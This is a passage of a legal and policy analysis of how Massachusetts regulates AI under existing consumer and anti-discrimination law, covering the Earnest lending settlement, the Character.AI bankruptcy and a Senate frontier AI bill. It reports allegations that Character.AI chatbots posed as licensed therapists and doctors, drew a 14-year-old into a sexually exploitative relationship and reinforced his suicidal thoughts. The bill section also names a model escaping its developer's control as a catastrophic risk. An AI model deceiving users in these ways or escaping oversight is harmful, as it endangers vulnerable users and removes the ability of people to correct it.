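If Campbell brought the same case over loans made today, the claim about denial notices would be her safest federal claim, because the CFPB did not change that part of Regulation B. She would need a court to reject the CFPB's reading to challenge the default-rate variable under federal law. The same is true of the green-card rule, unless she could prove that the lender meant to exclude people of particular national origins.

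The claim about overrides never depended on federal law. Even under the CFPB's revised commentary, discrimination could occur when staff use their discretion alongside a scoring system. The failure-to-test claim also remains available in theory, but a lender could now ask why it should have tested for something that federal law, as the CFPB reads it, allows.

Earnest still has to follow its agreement. The CFPB's rule may even lead to additional tests, because the agreement lists "changes in regulatory guidance" among the events that can require them.

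### Whether state law would be enough

Massachusetts could probably bring most of this case under state law alone, using Chapter 151B in place of federal lending law, though the Earnest settlement did not test that. *Lopez* recognized disparate impact under Chapter 151B in an employment case, so the attorney general would have to persuade a court to apply the same theory to loans. The Fair Housing Act, which gives plaintiffs in mortgage cases another federal claim, also does not cover student lenders.

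*Klairmont* would be a further obstacle, because a breach of Chapter 151B would not be enough by itself. Unfairness would be easier to show if the lender had found a disparity and ignored it than if it had never looked for one. The failure-to-test claim is valuable because, without it, a lender could benefit from not checking its models.

NCLC argues that the CFPB's interpretation should have "little or no sway" over how state courts read their own credit laws, and it lists Massachusetts among the states with strong ones. The CFPB itself wrote that it has neither the authority nor the expertise to tell lenders how to comply with other disparate-impact laws. Some lenders told the agency that they expected to remain subject to state claims.

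The FTC's position is less helpful to Massachusetts. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the agency had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims under federal anti-discrimination law. A lender sued under Chapter 93A could cite this, but an agency's decision not to enforce a type of claim is weaker evidence than a finding that the practice is fair.

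A successful federal challenge to state disparate-impact law would do more damage. The Mortgage Bankers Association, a lenders' trade group, has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. The group argues that the rule forces lenders toward race-conscious choices, which federal law prohibits, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026). If the court agrees, lenders will probably make the same argument in Massachusetts, and relying on Chapter 151B instead of federal lending law would not protect the attorney general's case.

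## Later chatbot action and the dispute over new AI statutes

Campbell's office had less success with Character.AI, a chatbot platform whose owner went bankrupt before the states investigating it could agree on terms. At the time, Massachusetts legislators were debating whether the state needed a new AI statute.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI users chat with AI "characters" such as celebrities and cartoon figures. Some characters could present themselves as therapists or doctors. Several states, including Massachusetts, began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, according to *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). The suit alleged that the chatbots had drawn the 14-year-old boy into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. The parties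 settled in October 2026, as Jones (2026) notes in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*.

Character Technologies, the platform's owner, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Two days later, Campbell and dozens of other attorneys general filed a notice telling the court that any sale must address their safety and privacy concerns. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states wrote that they had found possible violations of state privacy laws, as well as possible violations involving chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, minors' exposure to sexual and violent content, weak age checks and misleading safety claims. They had negotiated with the company but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy.

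In the notice, the states reserved the right to object to a sale and to bring enforcement actions, but the notice was not a lawsuit, and only Kentucky had sued by then. Bot Mutiny does not name any Massachusetts statute. Chapter 93A would be the natural one to apply to misleading safety claims. A chatbot that poses as a therapist and gets users to disclose their medical history is also similar to the fraudulent chatbots Campbell warned about in the advisory.

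The states wanted any buyer of the platform to, among other things:

- check users' ages by more than the birthdates they enter;
- restrict open-ended chats with minors;
- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys;
- train models on chats only in ways that users and parents had validly consented to.

The states also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale. Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as minors, but the states pointed out that this was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it.

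The condition on training goes further than the advisory, in which Campbell cited no law requiring consent to train a model on someone's data. To enforce the condition under Chapter 93A, she would probably have to show that the company had misled users about what it did with their chats.

On November 20 a group of states objected to the planned sale and asked the judge to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) names 41 states and the District of Columbia as taking part, but not Massachusetts. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the states complained that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data.

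Character.AI named the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The LLC, formed in November, had bid more than $32 million for the platform. Character.AI said the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The sale still needed court approval, and the judge had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

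Leaving out the minors' accounts will help only if the company knows which accounts belong to minors. The states had told the court that Character.AI had probably misclassified a significant amount of children's data as adult data. Jones adds that deleting a child's chats does not necessarily remove what a model learned from them.

### Who cites the Massachusetts record

Most of the people who cite the advisory or the Earnest settlement by name are lawyers advising businesses. Manatt's *Massachusetts Attorney General Issues Advisory on Artificial Intelligence* calls the advisory a reminder that "States don't need new legislation to regulate AI." Hudson Cook's article on Earnest is titled *No AI Law? No Problem*. Both warn clients that the attorney general can already act against them. Neither firm needs to show that existing law covers every serious risk from AI, and Manatt notes that *Klairmont*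 limits the rule on breaches of other protective laws.

The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further and argues that enforcing existing law is good policy. Its February 2025 post cites a similar advisory from California's attorney general rather than Campbell's.

In 2025, thirteen Massachusetts legislators who want new laws, all members of the Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity, wrote to the state's members of Congress to defend the states' power to regulate AI. They argued that there was too little federal AI and privacy law and that federal enforcement agencies had become much weaker. They mentioned neither the advisory nor Earnest.

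One of the committee's chairs has backed a bill that would add to existing law. Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) describes a proposal to make employers assess electronic monitoring tools for discriminatory outcomes. Chapter 151B already forbids employment discrimination, but the bill would expressly require employers to check for it.

### What existing law can and cannot do

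Chapter 93A cases tend to come late. Earnest stopped using the default-rate variable in its refinancing model in 2017 and settled in 2025. The states say Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025, and they were still negotiating when the company entered bankruptcy. Penalties are also less likely to deter a company that cannot pay them.

The attorney general can sometimes act before harm occurs, though. She can sue when a company is about to break the act, and in the failure-to-test claim against Earnest, her office treated missing safeguards as a violation in themselves. But her office has to learn about a product before it can act, and no court has accepted that claim. A duty before release would apply to every company it covers without an investigation, but it would also delay products that would have harmed nobody.

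A general standard is flexible enough to apply to a chatbot posing as a doctor, even if no legislator imagined one. Bot Mutiny reports that in May 2026 Pennsylvania's medical board acted over a Character.AI character that allegedly claimed to be a licensed doctor. However, a general standard gives companies little notice of what they have to do.

Campbell could reduce this problem without the legislature by issuing AI regulations under Chapter 93A, as she did for price disclosure. The regulations would have to be interpretations of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, so a company could challenge any duty that seemed too far removed from that ban.

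Deception cases depend heavily on what a company has told people. The states pointed out that Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell their personal information for money. Bot Mutiny, however, reads the policy as allowing the company to transfer user data. A company that promises less is harder to sue for deception, which leaves plaintiffs with the vaguer test of unfairness.

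The attorney general can demand documents and testimony, but cannot get test results from a company that never tested its model. A statute can require the company to test its model and report the results. The attorney general's office would then have to read those reports, so the law might achieve little if the legislature gave the office no extra staff.

Regulators can use existing consumer law to act against the models themselves once they have proof or an agreement. In their November filing, the Character.AI states cited cases in which the FTC had ordered companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Jones describes two of these cases, against the photo app Everalbum and the weight-loss company WW International. In both, the FTC imposed the remedy after the company had collected the data and built the models.

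### The Senate's frontier AI proposal

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate proposed a much more specific law for frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, as part of a long economic development bill, *Senate No. 3178* (2026). The bill would create a new Chapter 93M for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties would fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have annual revenues above $500 million.

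The proposal deals with catastrophic risk, defined as events in which a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Unfairly rejecting thousands of loan applicants would not qualify, so the bill would not replace the law that Campbell used against Earnest.

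The requirement for frequent outside reviews comes from an amendment by Senator Rush, printed as *Senate No. 3224* (2026). A large developer would have to publish a risk report at least every 180 days. It would also have to hire an independent evaluator within 30 days of each report, and at least once every 120 days in any event. The evaluator would:

- assess each type of catastrophic risk for itself;
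- check whether the company's own risk report was complete and well reasoned;
- get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents;
- publish its findings, with limited redactions.

The developer could pay the evaluator, but it could not make payment depend on the results. A separate annual audit would check whether the developer complied with the law and its own safety framework.

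The attorney general would set standards for evaluators, review reports of safety incidents and enforce the chapter in court. The table compares the main duties with what Chapter 93A already provides.

| Senate proposal | Chapter 93A |
|---|---|
| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Already bans deceptive claims in trade or commerce |
| Public risk report at least every 180 days | No general duty to publish one, though hiding an important fact from buyers can be deceptive |
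| Outside evaluation at least every 120 days | No general duty, though a company could agree to evaluations in a settlement |
| Report to the attorney general within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident | No equivalent |
| Protection for safety employees who report dangers | No equivalent |

In its settlement, Earnest agreed to some of the missing duties, including annual tests. But the company's own staff can run the tests, nobody has to publish the results, and the agreement doesn't bind other lenders.

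The gap is widest for models that a developer uses internally and never sells. The Senate proposal would require risk reports to cover such models if they are much more capable than the ones the company has released. Under Chapter 93A, Campbell would have to show that using the model internally was an act in trade or commerce and that it was unfair or deceptive, which would be difficult before anything had gone wrong.

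Chapter 93A is stricter on false statements than the Senate proposal, which exempts a false statement about risk if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, an exemption Chapter 93A lacks. But the proposal's penalties are higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $5,000 per violation under Chapter 93A.

Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the state could not use the evaluators' findings to halt AI development. Campbell might still use a published finding as evidence in a Chapter 93A case and ask a judge to stop the sale of a dangerous model. The judge would then have to decide whether selling the model was unfair, and earlier cases about cigarettes and cellar stairs would offer little guidance.

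### Anthropic, OpenAI and the bill's prospects

The proposal has divided the leading AI companies. Anthropic supports strict state laws as long as there is no federal standard, and Ryan quotes the company calling this bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country." OpenAI argues that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators fear. Anthropic also disagrees with Google about the bill, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

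OpenAI would prefer states to follow Illinois, which requires a yearly outside audit, mainly of whether a company follows its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, who heads OpenAI's state policy work, compared that audit to an annual car inspection, and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

The comparison is fair about the depth of the reviews, but the amendment would not require a developer to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. Any delay would presumably come from the work of the reviews, or from a company being reluctant to release a model shortly before a critical report. The argument for going beyond Illinois is that a company can fully comply with guidelines even if they are weak.

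The Illinois law is itself a new AI statute, so this part of the dispute is over what a new law should require. OpenAI's position is also not an argument for relying on existing law.

The bill was still undecided in early December. The House passed its version 148 to 2 on July 8, without any frontier AI provisions, as Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The Senate passed its version on July 24, and six negotiators from the two chambers had been working on a compromise since July 30. One of them, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions.

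The bill expires if it doesn't reach the governor before the session ends on January 5, 2027. The House majority leader, Michael Moran, said in November that he did not expect legislators to finish all 13 bills then under negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*). The negotiators could also agree on the economic measures and drop the AI provisions.

### What federal preemption would leave in place

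Congress could override any AI statute that Massachusetts passes. A federal law might also stop a case like Earnest, depending on how it treats general statutes, such as Chapter 93A, when a state applies them to AI.

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Earnest's loan scoring would count as an automated decision system in the ordinary sense of the term. The thirteen Massachusetts legislators warned that the moratorium was so broad that it might prevent the state from enforcing its existing limits on deepfake revenge porn made with AI.

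The House text exempted generally applicable laws that treated AI the same way as other systems that do the same job. This exception would probably have covered most of the Earnest case, because a lender must give accurate reasons for a denial whether a model or a loan officer made the decision, and the rules on discrimination apply in either case.

The failure-to-test claim would have been more vulnerable, because Campbell's office would have had to show that it expected similar checks from lenders that didn't use automated models. Earnest could have made the same objection to terms such as the model inventory. The US Senate removed the moratorium from the bill on July 1, 2025, nine days before Campbell announced the settlement.

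The federal effort against state AI laws continued in December 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order against them, according to Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission had also raised the possibility of preempting such laws. A coalition of 23 attorneys general opposed preemption in a letter to the agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2025).

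Some preemption proposals are narrower. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball would mainly preempt state rules on how developers design, train, evaluate and release models. Its findings support preserving state power over the use of AI, along with general consumer protection and civil rights laws. Massachusetts could then still sue a lender for discriminating, but it probably couldn't require the Senate's 120-day reviews. Earnest is slightly harder to classify because it both built and used its models. A lender like Earnest might accept the discrimination claim but argue that a state cannot dictate which kinds of model it builds.

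The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in Congress would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk, according to a summary on Capitol Releases. It covers much of the same ground as the Massachusetts Senate proposal but has almost nothing to do with lending discrimination. A broader draft that emerged from US Senate negotiations in September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft's effect on Chapter 93A would depend on whether "state AI laws" included general laws applied to AI.

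Preemption therefore gives even supporters of new statutes a reason to keep using existing ones, which Congress is less likely to displace. If Campbell issued detailed AI regulations under Chapter 93A, companies would have clearer notice, but the regulations would look more like the AI-specific rules that Congress wants to override.

An exception for general laws would not protect Massachusetts from every federal challenge. The mortgage lenders' argument against New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, for example, does not depend on whether a lender uses AI.
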